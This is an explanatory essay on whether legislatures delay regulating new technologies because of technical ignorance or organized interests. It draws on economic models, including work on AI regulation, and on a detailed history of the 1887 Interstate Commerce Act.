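# Does legislative delay on new technologies track technical complexity or organized interests?

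## What is legislative delay, and how could two explanations of it be told apart?

Legislative delay is the time between a stated starting point in a new technology's history and the first general statute on it. A general statute sets rules for a whole technology or industry rather than a single incident or narrow use. This delay has varied widely. The United States Congress passed a law on atomic energy within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, but American railroads carried paying passengers for more than half a century before Congress regulated them in 1887.

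Under the knowledge-deficit explanation of legislative delay, legislatures are slow because they do not yet understand the technology or its effects. Under the competing interest-group explanation, timing depends on which organized interests (firms, trade bodies, professions, unions or campaigns that act together to influence law) want a statute, oppose it or disagree among themselves about it. Better technical advice should shorten the delay if the obstacle is ignorance, but it will do little if the obstacle is a determined opponent.

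### Where the clock starts

Any figure for delay depends on its starting date. In 1922 the American sociologist William F. Ogburn tried to measure how late the United States had adopted workmen's compensation, under which injured workers receive set payments without having to sue their employers. He could easily date the laws' adoption. New York passed a general act in 1910, five states had laws in force by the start of 1912, and forty did by 1920. The starting date was harder to establish because nobody had counted early industrial accidents. Ogburn took the 3.5 million men in industrial work in 1870, assumed a death rate close to that of 1913, about one per thousand, and estimated about 3,500 deaths a year. He concluded that the country had needed compensation laws by some point between 1850 and 1870, dated their general adoption to about 1915, and put the lag at roughly half a century.

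Other starting points give quite different answers. Measured to New York's act, the wait is 69 years from 1841, when an American employer first escaped liability by blaming a fellow worker of the injured man. It is eight years from Maryland's narrow compensation law of 1902. Ogburn's own starting point also rests on a judgment about when a law was *needed*, and *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of his idea, reports that critics attacked it for its subjectivity. Dated events are safer. Four of them matter for any technology:

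- **First commercial use:** the year in which someone first sold the technology or a service that relied on it.
- **First organized demand:** the year in which an organized interest first asked a legislature for a general law.
- **First bill or recorded vote:** the year in which a legislator first introduced a general bill, or in which a chamber first voted on one.
- **First general statute:** the year of enactment.

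The choice of starting date can determine which explanation the evidence seems to support. Counting from first commercial use overstates the delay because it includes years when the technology was used too little to trouble anyone. Counting from organized demand can understate the delay because people harmed by a technology may be too scattered to organize until late, if ever, and a delay caused by their weakness then looks short. The date of the first bill is also an unreliable start, since a bill takes little effort to introduce but a strong opponent may discourage anyone serious from introducing one. Giving all four dates, including enactment, at least shows which interval took the most time. Where no general statute exists yet, the delay has no final length, which is a particular problem for statistical analysis.

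### Delay from ignorance

Ogburn claimed that machines, buildings and other material things change first, and that the customs and laws fitted to them change later. He called the interval a cultural lag. Later talk of law "falling behind" technology follows the same pattern, but Ogburn put only part of the blame on missing knowledge. Although he thought governments often lacked workable new ideas, he ruled this out for workmen's compensation, since Germany had a working plan in 1884 that Americans could have copied. He blamed state legislatures that met only every two years, and a society of unlike groups, in which one class needed the law but the whole society had to pass it. He thought the laws would have come sooner if everyone had been a worker at risk of injury. The best-known early account of lag therefore already contains much of the interest-group explanation.

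David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have harmful effects and can still change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. The writer Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quotes the first half of what became known as the Collingridge dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The second half is that by the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow.

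Only the first half of Collingridge's dilemma is about knowledge. The second half is about entrenchment. By then firms have invested and users have adapted, so both would lose something if the technology were controlled. If Collingridge is right, a legislature might wait at first because it does not know the technology's effects, and later because it can no longer easily act.

The modern version is called the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on the charge that science is accelerating while oversight fails to keep up. In the introduction, Andrew Askland argues that lawmakers need facts both to work out which principles suit a problem and to apply them. Askland's example is rules on information technology and privacy, which describe practices that have changed by the time the rules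 take effect. In the foreword, the philosopher Peter French goes further and calls it virtually impossible to predict the important effects of emerging technologies on whole populations. French notes that nobody funding military computer networks in the 1960s could have foreseen the internet.

This is a serious argument for caution about early rules, but it doesn't fully explain delay, because a legislature can act without knowing the details. It can set a goal and delegate the detailed rules to an agency with technical staff. Ignorance therefore explains the lack of a rule on, say, permissible radiation doses better than it explains the lack of an agency.

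### Delay from interests

The same foreword describes a legislature acting quickly. In 1811 skilled English weavers, the Luddites, began smashing the textile machines that were putting them out of work, and they destroyed about 1,100 in roughly three months. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. The law did not regulate mechanized industry in general, and Marchant and colleagues include the story for a different purpose, but members of Parliament did not need to foresee the effects of factory production to protect the machines' owners.

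The economist Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, took up the question of why owners might so often be better placed than the people whom a technology harms. Suppose a law would be worth $10 million to an industry of ten equal firms. Each firm would gain $1 million, so any one of them could pay for a $500,000 lobbying campaign by itself and come out ahead. Now suppose blocking the law is worth the same $10 million to a million consumers. Each would gain $10 if the law were blocked, whether or not they had contributed, so almost nobody contributes. Olson (2008) explained in *Collective Action* that the incentive to act shrinks as the group grows and finally disappears.

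Large groups can overcome this problem with what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who do not. Unions make membership a condition of employment, and professional bodies offer their members insurance, referrals and journals. These incentives take time to set up, and established groups can do so more easily than newcomers or the poor. This suggests that when a technology is new, a handful of producers can organize early, while the people who bear its risks may take years to find one another.

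The bias has exceptions. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, in *The Paradox of Group Size*, objects that large constituencies contain more resources and more potential contributors, and that a cause may need only a minimum number of committed people. In the United States, African Americans and women have produced far larger movements than small constituencies have. A diffuse public can therefore force a law through if enough of its members care intensely.

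In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler added that an industry may want regulation. The state can compel people, which no firm can lawfully do, and an industry can use that power to keep out new rivals, fix prices, hamper substitutes or collect subsidies. He wrote that regulation "as a rule" is acquired by the industry and works mainly for its benefit. ProMarket (2021), an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this argument to Olson's idea that compact groups of producers beat unorganized consumers. A fifty-year reassessment, also in ProMarket, calls the "as a rule" line the prime example of Stigler claiming too much. But even if only some industries seek regulation, a statute that passes quickly may be a sign of industry demand.

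Trucks were a new technology in Stigler's example, and before 1925 American trucks worked almost entirely inside cities. By the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads, every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers had more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail haul was longer, which left railroads with less to fear. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks. The result for roads could equally reflect concern for protecting public highways, and his analysis explains how strict the laws were, not when they were passed.

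Stigler tested timing directly, using the licensing of occupations. For each of 11 occupations, he took the year each state first regulated entry and tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained their laws sooner. Nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. Some of the others were in the opposite direction, and Stigler wrote that the results were "not robust". The result for veterinarians is more suggestive. They were the only occupation in the sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed them later. This fits his argument that opponents who can organize will "weaken, delay, or prevent the legislation", but one occupation is thin evidence for a general rule.

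### What each explanation predicts

If legislatures delay because they do not understand a technology, delay should increase with its technical complexity, meaning the specialist knowledge needed to understand it and foresee its effects. If they delay because of organized interests, delay should vary with those interests' support and opposition.

| Comparison | If ignorance causes delay | If organized interests cause delay |
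|---|---|---|
| Between technologies | Harder technologies wait longer | The wait depends on who wants or opposes a law, even among equally hard technologies |
| Between questions about one technology | All questions wait about equally long | Some questions get a statute fast and others wait for decades |
| Just before a statute | Experts settle the main facts | The industry asks for a law, or splits over one |
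| After experts settle the facts | A statute follows soon | Delay continues for as long as opponents can block |

Comparing questions about one technology is probably the most informative test, because the machines, the legislators and the period stay the same. One question can be much harder than another, though, so the comparison is most informative when a legislature answers the harder question first.

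Comparisons between technologies are easier to get wrong because technical complexity can be confused with policy complexity, which is how long, intricate and interlinked the text of a bill is. Bargaining among interests can lengthen a bill by adding exemptions and special terms. A finding that intricate bills take more time would therefore be weak evidence about whether legislators understood the technology.

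The Delaney Clause is an example of delay that continued after the facts were known. Congress enacted the clause in 1958 to ban any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most foods contain traces of possible carcinogens. Congress did not revise the clause until 1996. Writers on the pacing problem use the case to show law lagging behind science. The science was known for most of those years, so ignorance cannot explain such a delay. But the delay alone does not prove that organized interests caused it, since Congress may have had other priorities.

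Some cases will support both explanations, because technical complexity can also increase an industry's influence. Legislators who lack expertise may depend on the industry for facts, and the industry may gain the strength to block a law while legislators wait to learn more about the technology.

### Other causes that a test must allow for

A legislature may also delay because it lacks the constitutional power to act, or because it fears that courts will strike down its law. Courts struck down the early workers' compensation laws of Maryland, Montana and New York, which gave later legislators a reason to hesitate unrelated to accident statistics or lobbying.

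Countries differ in their number of veto points, the stages at which one body or group of lawmakers can stop a bill. A bill in Congress has to survive committees and pass two chambers, and the president may refuse to sign it. Each additional stage helps opponents, who need to win only once. A long delay in a system with many such stages may therefore reflect its rules as much as the strength of any industry. A change of majority can also revive or kill a bill even when knowledge and lobbying stay the same. Kaal's *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity* lists two-party gridlock among the causes of the pacing problem, along with legislators' disagreement over how to update old statutes.

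Kaal also lists the need for a crisis. Disasters make the two explanations hard to tell apart, because an explosion or a poisoning both teaches legislators something about a technology and makes inaction politically risky for them. Checking what legislators knew beforehand can help separate these effects. If engineers had already described the danger to a committee, the disaster probably changed the politics more than it changed what legislators knew.

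### Does law lag behind technology at all?

Sheila Jasanoff and other scholars of science and technology studies reject the idea that law lags behind technology. In an outline for the 2025–26 Clarendon Law Lectures, the University of Oxford writes that the idea that facts and artifacts come first and norms afterwards "profoundly misrepresents" how law, science and technology relate. On this view, the three shape one another from the start. Jasanoff (2007) adds in *Making Order* that law operates far beyond the courtroom, so a search for new statutes will miss much of it. Contract, property, patent and negligence law, for example, already apply to an invention on the day someone first sells it.

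Ogburn's own example supports this. Law governed workplace injuries as American industry grew, and it favored employers. From 1841 judges developed rules under which an employer was not liable if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been injured through a fellow worker's negligence. In one New York inquiry into 902 accidents, 44 percent of the injured received nothing, even for medical expenses.

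The objection is a sound warning, but it does not invalidate the measure. Legislative delay is the number of years until a legislature sets general rules of its own, and that event can be dated whatever law applied before. The measure also does not imply that sooner is better. The Bridge (2018), which takes the side of innovation's advocates, suggests that to them the pacing problem looks more like a "pacing benefit". Jasanoff herself accepts that some lag exists. *The Ethics of Invention*, Times Higher Education's review of her book of that name, reports her argument that legal protections usually arrive after the technology does.

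Her critique does help test whether ignorance or interests explain delay. If existing law already governs a new technology, inaction favors someone, who then has a reason to defend it. Employers had a reason to defend the old negligence rules for as long as those rules lasted, however well everyone understood the machines.

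## Can waiting to learn let an industry gain the power to block a law?

While a legislature waits to understand a technology, the industry may become strong enough to block a law. In that case, ignorance causes the first part of the delay and organized interests cause the rest, so the two explanations are compatible. The idea resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but it concerns legislative votes, while his dilemma concerned the general difficulty of changing a technology. Economists and lawyers have developed the idea mostly in theory, so their work shows how such a delay could happen better than it shows how often one does.

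### The case for waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector can switch to a new technology that speeds up growth in output but may turn out to be harmful. Some sectors that adopt it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one look less likely, so society does best to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and the others later.

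For each sector, the model compares the extra output from using the technology this year with an expected loss. That loss is the chance that a disaster arrives this year, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the value of everything it would then lose. In the model's numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, any disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. The estimated chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. The best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every sector.

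If the technology improves faster, the best path takes almost 60 years, because the harm grows with the technology's abilities. At the example's discount rate of 4 percent, a yearly harm that starts at $1 has a present value of about $71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

In this model, firms left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use or a "regulatory sandbox" could slow them down. In a sandbox, low-risk sectors adopt freely while high-risk sectors have to wait until a set date.

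This assumes that knowledge comes with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning only from use. Laboratory tests can work well for drugs or building materials, but they work less well when the harm depends on how millions of people respond, as with a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short trial.

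Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 40 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 per period. Using it everywhere in the first period loses 0.2 on average but reveals whether it is harmful. People then keep it only if it is safe, which gives them a 60 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second period. That period is therefore worth 0.6 on average, and the whole plan gains 0.4. If nobody could drop the technology, the same plan would lose 0.4. Gans concludes that learning from use generally favors faster adoption when people can reverse it. When they cannot, an optimistic planner should slow down, while a pessimistic one may still allow some use in order to learn.

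### How growth becomes political power

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, accepts that lawmakers learn mainly from use, and asks whether they will still be able to act on what they learn. His argument has five steps:

1. Lawmakers cannot write a good law until they know what harm a technology does.
2. They learn this mostly by watching people use it.
3. Wider use means a larger industry.
4. A larger industry has more political power, and it can use that power to block or reshape a law.
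5. By the time lawmakers know what to do, they may no longer be able to do it.

In Gans's model, people either can or cannot withdraw a technology. In Callander's argument, their ability to withdraw it shrinks as the industry grows.

Political power does not simply follow market size, because it depends on the votes that an industry can deliver. Callander names four sources:

- **Numbers:** how many voters work in the industry or for its suppliers.
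- **Message:** how much sympathy the public has for the industry.
- **Money:** what the industry can spend on politics.
- **Coverage:** where its voters live, given the electoral rules. Jobs spread over 30 states should count for more in the US Senate than the same number of jobs in one state.

A new industry can have money to spend on politics early on. Callander points to cryptocurrency firms, which used their enormous market valuations to become the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. He also expects the first firms in a market to use their political power against later rivals by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own designs. New entrants then have a reason to copy those designs, and better ones may go untried.

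Callander offers no data on how quickly any of this happens. The argument also depends on the industry opposing the law. Stigler argued that an industry may seek a law, and in that case the industry's growth would bring one sooner. The argument also leaves out the people the technology harms, who may organize as their number grows.

### A race with invented numbers

This invented example shows how much can depend on a single year. Suppose legislators' knowledge of a technology starts at 20 points and rises by 15 a year, and a sound law needs 80. At the start, four senators are willing to block any bill on the technology, and their number doubles every year. Ending debate on most bills in the US Senate takes 60 of 100 votes, so 41 senators can block one.

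| Year | Knowledge, gaining 15 a year | Knowledge, gaining 20 a year | Blocking senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 1 | 35 | 40 | 8 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 16 |
| 3 | 65 | 80 | 32 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | 64 |

At 15 points a year, the law is ready in year 4, but opposition rises to 64 senators that year, more than the 41 needed to block it. At 20 points a year, the law is ready in year 3, when only 32 senators oppose it, so it can pass.

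In the slower case, slow learning and a strong industry were both necessary to prevent a law. Faster learning would have produced one, and so would starting with two opponents instead of four, because there would then have been 32 in year 4, too few to block it. A historian who studied only the first three years would correctly find few opponents and many unsettled questions, and would blame ignorance, while one who started in year 4 would correctly find settled facts and 64 opponents, and would blame the industry.

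One test for telling the explanations apart is whether delay continues after experts settle the facts. Continued delay points to organized interests, but earlier ignorance of the facts may have given those interests time to become strong enough to block a law. Showing that this happened would require evidence from the early years that opponents were then too weak to block a bill. If they could have blocked one from the start, interests alone could explain the delay.

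Speeding up adoption may not help. Suppose wider use raises learning to 20 points a year but makes the number of blockers triple each year instead of double. The blockers reach 36 in year 2 and pass 41 soon afterwards, well before the law is ready in year 3. Faster adoption helps only if it speeds up learning more than it strengthens the industry.

### Two remedies, and a problem with one of them

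Callander's first remedy is to separate market power from politics by giving an independent agency authority over the technology. Because such a law can leave the details to the agency, it might need only 50 points of knowledge in the invented race. It would then be ready in year 2, when it would face 16 blockers. Once the agency exists, the need for a large majority in the Senate helps protect it from later political pressure.

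Callander suggests a new agency dedicated to AI. He asks how American finance might look if Congress had created its consumer protection bureau before the industry's malpractice of the 2000s. A more modest step would be to assign AI to one existing agency early, so that firms cannot choose the friendliest regulator. He accepts that the industry might still capture the agency.

His second remedy is to stop the sources of political power from building up in the same firms. Regulation might, for example, separate the companies with the most money from those with many employees and a popular message. Callander hopes that a divided industry would be too weak to overwhelm the political system, and that competing firms would reveal what they know about the technology when they lobby.

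His earlier work gives a reason to doubt this last hope. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, study a regulator who must decide whether to approve an innovation when only the firms know its effects. New entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves, so they will recommend any version that profits them, whatever it does to society, and the regulator has little reason to believe them. An established firm already earns money from the old technology, so its support for the new one is more credible. But it gives that support only if it expects to win the new market.

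More competition makes this less likely. In the model, each firm is equally likely to develop the best product, which takes the whole market. With two firms, the established one wins half the time, and with ten it wins a tenth of the time. The regulator therefore hears less useful advice as the number of firms grows. If she mainly wants to avoid harm, her chance of approving anything falls toward zero.

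Callander and Li illustrate this with FM radio in the 1930s. RCA, the dominant American radio company, told the Federal Communications Commission that FM would interfere with existing stations and with television. The commission imposed restrictions that held FM back for well over a decade.

In the model, nobody may use the technology without permission, so the main prediction is that good products will stay off the market. The model does not directly explain why a legislature fails to restrict a technology that people already use. But it shows that dividing an industry may both weaken its political power and leave lawmakers less informed.

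### Do agencies face the same race?

If a legislature hands the problem to an agency, the agency may also wait too long. Wansley (2016) argues in *Regulation of Emerging Risk* that US administrative law requires agencies to have substantial information before they regulate, so they put off making rules while a technology's effects remain uncertain. Young industries use that time to consolidate and gain political influence. By the time an agency has enough evidence to justify a rule, the industry can defeat it.

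Wansley applied his theory to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and fracking, which forces fluid underground to release oil and gas; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and e-cigarettes; and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and driverless cars. Later events only partly support the theory.

E-cigarettes best fit the pattern of an industry gaining power while regulators wait to learn more. The FDA extended its tobacco rules to them in May 2016. In 2017, although it had already found enough evidence to regulate, the agency gave manufacturers of products already on sale until 2022 to apply for approval. A federal court later moved that deadline forward to 2020. But a new administration had taken office between the rule and the postponement, so the industry's growth may not be the main reason for the delay.

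Fracking fits this pattern less well because Congress exempted most of it from federal rules on underground injection in 2005. The EPA therefore lacked legal authority over most fracking injection, as well as evidence about it. But in 2016 the agency forbade operators to send fracking wastewater to public sewage plants.

Driverless cars are hard to fit into a theory in which growing industries block regulation, because the industry wanted a federal law and couldn't get one. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have set national rules, with support from companies developing the cars. The bill died in the Senate, where several Democrats thought its safety provisions were too weak. In 2021 the highway safety agency began requiring companies to report crashes.

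Wansley proposes letting agencies temporarily ban a risky technology while they organize experiments on it. These experiments could supply knowledge without letting the industry grow, much like the lab learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume. But they could miss effects that appear only when millions of people use the technology. An agency would also need the legal power to impose the ban before the industry was strong enough to resist it.

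### When everyone agrees that the law is out of date

Lawmakers may delay even when they understand a problem and agree that they should fix it. In *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, Callander and Martin (2016) study laws that become less effective as the world changes. They write, for example, that rules designed for stocks and bonds failed to monitor mortgage-backed securities and credit default swaps before the 2008 financial crisis.

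In their model, one politician proposes a new law and another, whose vote is decisive, accepts or rejects it. Both want the law to work well, but they disagree about its political direction. As the old law deteriorates, the second politician will accept a larger move in the proposer's direction to get it fixed. Their example is early automobiles. After thousands of children died, everyone agreed that traffic laws had to change, but the new laws favored drivers over pedestrians, reflecting the balance of political power at the time.

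If both politicians see the damage as it happens, they repair the law at once, but if one sees it earlier, they may reject deals and let it build up. Callander and Martin find that slow deterioration is more likely to build up this way, while a sudden crisis brings a quick response. This could help explain why disasters so often come before statutes.

Callander gave a more partisan example in an interview with Waikar (2017), *Why Politicians Have Incentives to Let Outdated Policies Linger*. Politicians in both American parties thought the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, needed changes. Callander suggested that Republicans held back repairs because a worsening law gave them more leverage to move health policy to the right. *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2024) extends the theory to parties, with the majority using its power to propose laws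 and the minority obstructing.

This work mainly concerns revising old laws. But the same bargaining could delay a first statute, since the older laws that already cover a new technology may fit it badly. Bargaining could then explain the wait without technical ignorance or industry lobbying.

### The defense of delay

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures usually do better to leave new technologies to existing law. He thinks courts can adapt the general law on fraud, negligence and defamation case by case. He also thinks people tend to respond to an invention first with wonder, then with fear, and then by legislating, a pattern he traces from the printing press and the elevator to AI.

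He also argues that more time may not be enough for legislators to learn what they need. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says that much of this information is scattered among individuals, who often discover their own preferences only when they have to choose, so no committee could collect it. He points out that experts still dispute the health effects of moderate drinking after at least a century of interest in the question. In the invented race, this means legislators might never reach 80 points.

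Dickinson also warns that early laws protect established firms. California passed its consumer privacy law in 2018 to avoid a stricter ballot initiative funded by a property developer. Industry groups lobbied to shape the law rather than block it, and large companies could absorb its costs more easily than small ones. He accepts that the law expanded users' rights.

Mistakes in a statute can also outlast the technology that prompted it. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) criticize bills in California and New York that identified the most advanced AI models by the computing power used to train them. They argue that as computing power grows, such a threshold will cover many more models than legislators intended. If legislatures must act, they want laws that expire unless renewed, take effect only once an agency can enforce them, and require a later review of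 their results.

These are good reasons not to write detailed rules early, but weaker reasons to postpone every kind of law. Dickinson wants restrictions to follow proven harm, an approach he writes "implies sequence". According to the race argument, that sequence may fail because the industry may be able to block a statute by the time the harm is clear. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting does not support this approach, because they would hold back the technology while society learns. Dickinson would let the technology spread and delay the law, and an industry can gain power during that delay.

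Dickinson's best answer is that courts can act without the votes of 60 senators. An injured person can sue a manufacturer no matter how many allies it has in Congress, and Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. But lawsuits are a poor remedy for irreversible harm. A powerful industry may also persuade Congress to limit its liability. Dickinson himself criticizes the special protection from lawsuits that Congress has given online companies.

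His warning about established firms is partly an argument against delay. If large technology companies can already shape a privacy law, waiting for them to grow is unlikely to produce a law they influence less. But the warning also casts doubt on the early window that Callander hopes to use. When the firms developing a new technology are already rich and well connected, they may be able to block or rewrite a bill from the first year.

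The two sides also disagree about whether laws should be easy to undo. Suppose an industry has 50 allies in the Senate. They could block the renewal of a temporary law but not repeal a permanent one. An expiry date therefore gives a growing industry a second chance to defeat a good law, though it also protects the public from outdated rules.

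## Why did Congress not regulate the railroads until 1887?

Congress passed no general law on railroads for 57 years after the first American lines opened, and for much of that time it helped companies build them. The Senate Select Committee on Interstate Commerce reported in 1886 that the country's railroads had grown from 23 miles in 1830 to more than 125,000.

| Event | Year | Years since the previous event |
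|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1830 | |
| First organized demand, the "pro rata" movement | 1858 | 28 |
| First recorded vote in Congress on a general bill | 1874 | 16 |
| First general statute, the Interstate Commerce Act | 1887 | 13 |

The pro rata movement wanted railroads to charge in proportion to distance. It developed in the mid-Atlantic states and mainly lobbied state legislatures, so 1858 is a rather early date from which to measure Congress's delay.

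The delay before 1858 is the easiest to explain. The Senate committee wrote that in the early years the question was "how to get railroads, not how to control them". Congress granted about 155 million acres of public land for railroad building between 1850 and 1871. According to *A Congressional History of Railways in the United States* (Haney, 1910), regulation began to take up more of Congress's attention than aid around 1870.

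People in places that still lacked a railroad had a reason to oppose regulation, because it might scare off investors. Kanazawa and Noll (1994), in *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation*, looked for evidence of this concern in Illinois's 1870 vote on a new constitution, in which citizens voted separately on provisions to regulate railroads and grain warehouses. Rural communities throughout the state strongly favored regulation, but support was significantly weaker in counties without a railroad. Regulation apparently did not slow investment after all. One state's vote is indirect evidence about Congress, but it suggests that some of the early delay came from people who expected to gain from more railroads.

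### Short hauls, pools and rebates

The dispute that reached Congress was about prices. Several railroads competed for through traffic between Chicago and the Atlantic ports, and barges on the Great Lakes competed with all of them. Most farm towns had one railroad and no water route. Suppose competition kept the price of sending a carload of grain from Chicago to New York at $40. The only railroad serving a town halfway along the route could charge farmers there $50 for half the distance. Kanazawa and Noll report that most rural shippers did pay more for short hauls than the price of long hauls on competitive routes.

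A short-haul pricing rule forbids a railroad from charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one that includes it, on the same line and in the same direction. The railroad in the example could obey by lowering the town's price to $40, raising the Chicago price to $50, or charging everyone something in between. Farmers near the line might therefore gain at the expense of shippers in Chicago and farther west, so shippers did not all want the same law.

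Reformers also objected to pools and rebates. In a pool, rival railroads agreed to divide their traffic or revenue so none gained by cutting prices. A rebate was a partial refund to a favored customer, often a large one that could take its business elsewhere.

### From the McCrary bill to the Interstate Commerce Act

In 1873 Congress passed a narrow law against cruelty to animals in transit, which Haney counts as the first positive regulation of interstate commerce. By then the Grange, a national farmers' organization, was pressing for control of freight charges. Several midwestern states passed "Granger laws", and Iowa's law of 1874 set rates directly. But a state that regulated harshly risked driving railroad capital to states with looser rules, which gave farmers and merchants a reason to turn to Congress.

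Poole and Rosenthal (1994), in *Congress and Railroad Regulation*, followed every significant vote from 1874 to 1887. The first bill, from Iowa Republican George McCrary, would have banned unreasonable freight charges and created a board with power to set maximum rates. The House passed it in March 1874 by 121 to 115. Republicans held 54 Senate seats to the Democrats' 19, but the Senate never brought the bill to the floor. Poole and Rosenthal suspect that party leaders let farm-state Republicans vote for it in the House to please their voters, without intending it to become law.

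Independent oil refiners, under pressure from John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, then took up the issue. James Hopkins, a Pittsburgh Democrat, introduced a bill for them that would have banned rebates and required railroads to post their prices. A lawyer for the refiners revised it in 1877. John Reagan, a Texas Democrat, reworked it in 1878 and managed it for most of the next decade. The House passed Reagan's bill in December 1878 by 139 to 104, but it did not become law.

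By 1882 Republicans controlled the House again, and their Commerce Committee refused to release Reagan's new bill. He asked the full House to take it from the committee. Members voted 121 to 78 in his favor, or 61 percent, but the rules required two-thirds.

Democrats regained the House that autumn. In December 1884, Reagan's bill nearly failed over racial discrimination in passenger service, an issue unrelated to freight. James O'Hara, a Black Republican from North Carolina, moved to ban such discrimination, and the House agreed by 134 to 97. O'Hara may well have been sincere, since he consistently supported civil rights, but other supporters of the amendment probably hoped it would make southern Democrats vote against the whole bill. Reagan's side spent two days undoing the change and won a clause allowing "separate but equal" facilities by 132 to 124. The House passed the bill in January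 1885.

The Senate responded with a bill managed by Shelby Cullom, an Illinois Republican. Reagan wanted firm bans on pools, rebates and high short-haul prices, enforced by the courts. Cullom's bill created a commission with wide discretion, had only a weak short-haul rule, and did not ban pools. The chambers could not agree. In 1886 the Senate passed a new version of Cullom's bill by 47 to 4, and the House passed Reagan's by 192 to 41.

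In October 1886, while both bills were pending, the Supreme Court decided the *Wabash* case, a dispute between a railroad and the state of Illinois. It held that a state had no power over the price of any part of a shipment that crossed state lines. Reagan and Cullom then agreed on a compromise. Reagan got his ban on pools and accepted a commission. The short-haul rule was stricter than the Senate's version, but the new Interstate Commerce Commission could grant exceptions. The Senate approved the compromise by 43 to 15 and the House by 219 to 41. President Grover Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act on February 4, 1887.

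Scholars disagree about how much the *Wabash* decision mattered. Haney thought it made a federal law more urgent, and the political scientist Morris Fiorina argued that the chambers would have stayed deadlocked without it. Poole and Rosenthal answer that both chambers were already determined to legislate and disagreed only about the form. They admit that they cannot settle the question from the votes, because the House never voted on the same pair of alternatives before and after the decision. But the decision cannot explain why both chambers had passed bills by early 1885, before it was issued. From then on, Congress had the votes for a law but was delayed by disagreement over which one to pass.

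### Did railroad interests decide the votes?

*Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1989) explains the Act as a bargain among interests with influence in different parts of Congress. Committees and the two chambers can each block a bill, and an interest may be strong in one and weak in another. The paper argues that the law gave some benefits to railroads and some to others, notably short-haul shippers. If this is right, the delay was largely a matter of bargaining.

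Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, tested the part of this theory that links a member's vote to the district's railroad interests. They compared how well those interests and the member's general voting record predicted the vote.

Their method uses every vote of a legislator's career, including those on tariffs, money and pensions, to place each legislator as a point on a map, with members who often vote together close together. In the 1880s the horizontal direction mainly separated southern Democrats, who were hostile to large corporations, from Republicans friendly to them. The vertical direction roughly separated farm districts from cities. For each vote, the computer draws the line that best divides predicted yes votes from predicted no votes, and each wrong prediction counts as an error.

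The number of errors means little by itself, because lopsided votes are easy to predict. Poole and Rosenthal therefore compare the map with a simple guess that everyone votes with the majority. That guess is wrong once for every member of the minority. The *proportional reduction in error* is the share of those mistakes that the map avoids:

**(minority votes − the map's errors) ÷ minority votes**

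On the McCrary bill, the simple guess makes 115 errors and the map makes 44, so the map's score is (115 − 44) ÷ 115, or about 0.62. A score of 1 means that the map predicts every vote correctly, and 0 means that it does no better than the guess. Poole and Rosenthal's table gives 0.63, which would be the score if the map made 43 errors. A map with only the horizontal direction scores 0.57.

| House vote | For–against | Proportional reduction in error |
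|---|---|---|
| Pass the McCrary bill, March 1874 | 121–115 | 0.63 |
| Pass the Reagan bill, December 1878 | 139–104 | 0.19 |
| Take Reagan's bill from committee, June 1882 | 121–78 | 0.53 |
| Remove the short-haul rule, January 1885 | 90–128 | 0.68 |
| Choose Reagan's bill over Cullom's, July 1886 | 134–104 | 0.78 |
| Pass the Interstate Commerce Act, January 1887 | 219–41 | 0.04 |

The last score is low because the vote was one-sided and the few opponents did not come from one part of the map. On the closer votes, the scores show one coalition breaking up and another forming. In 1874 Republicans supported regulation by 116 to 44 and Democrats opposed it by 69 to 5. In 1878 both parties split, and members' general positions barely predicted their votes. By 1886 southern Democrats formed the core of support for Reagan's bill, and nearly all midwestern Democrats and some midwestern Republicans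 joined them.

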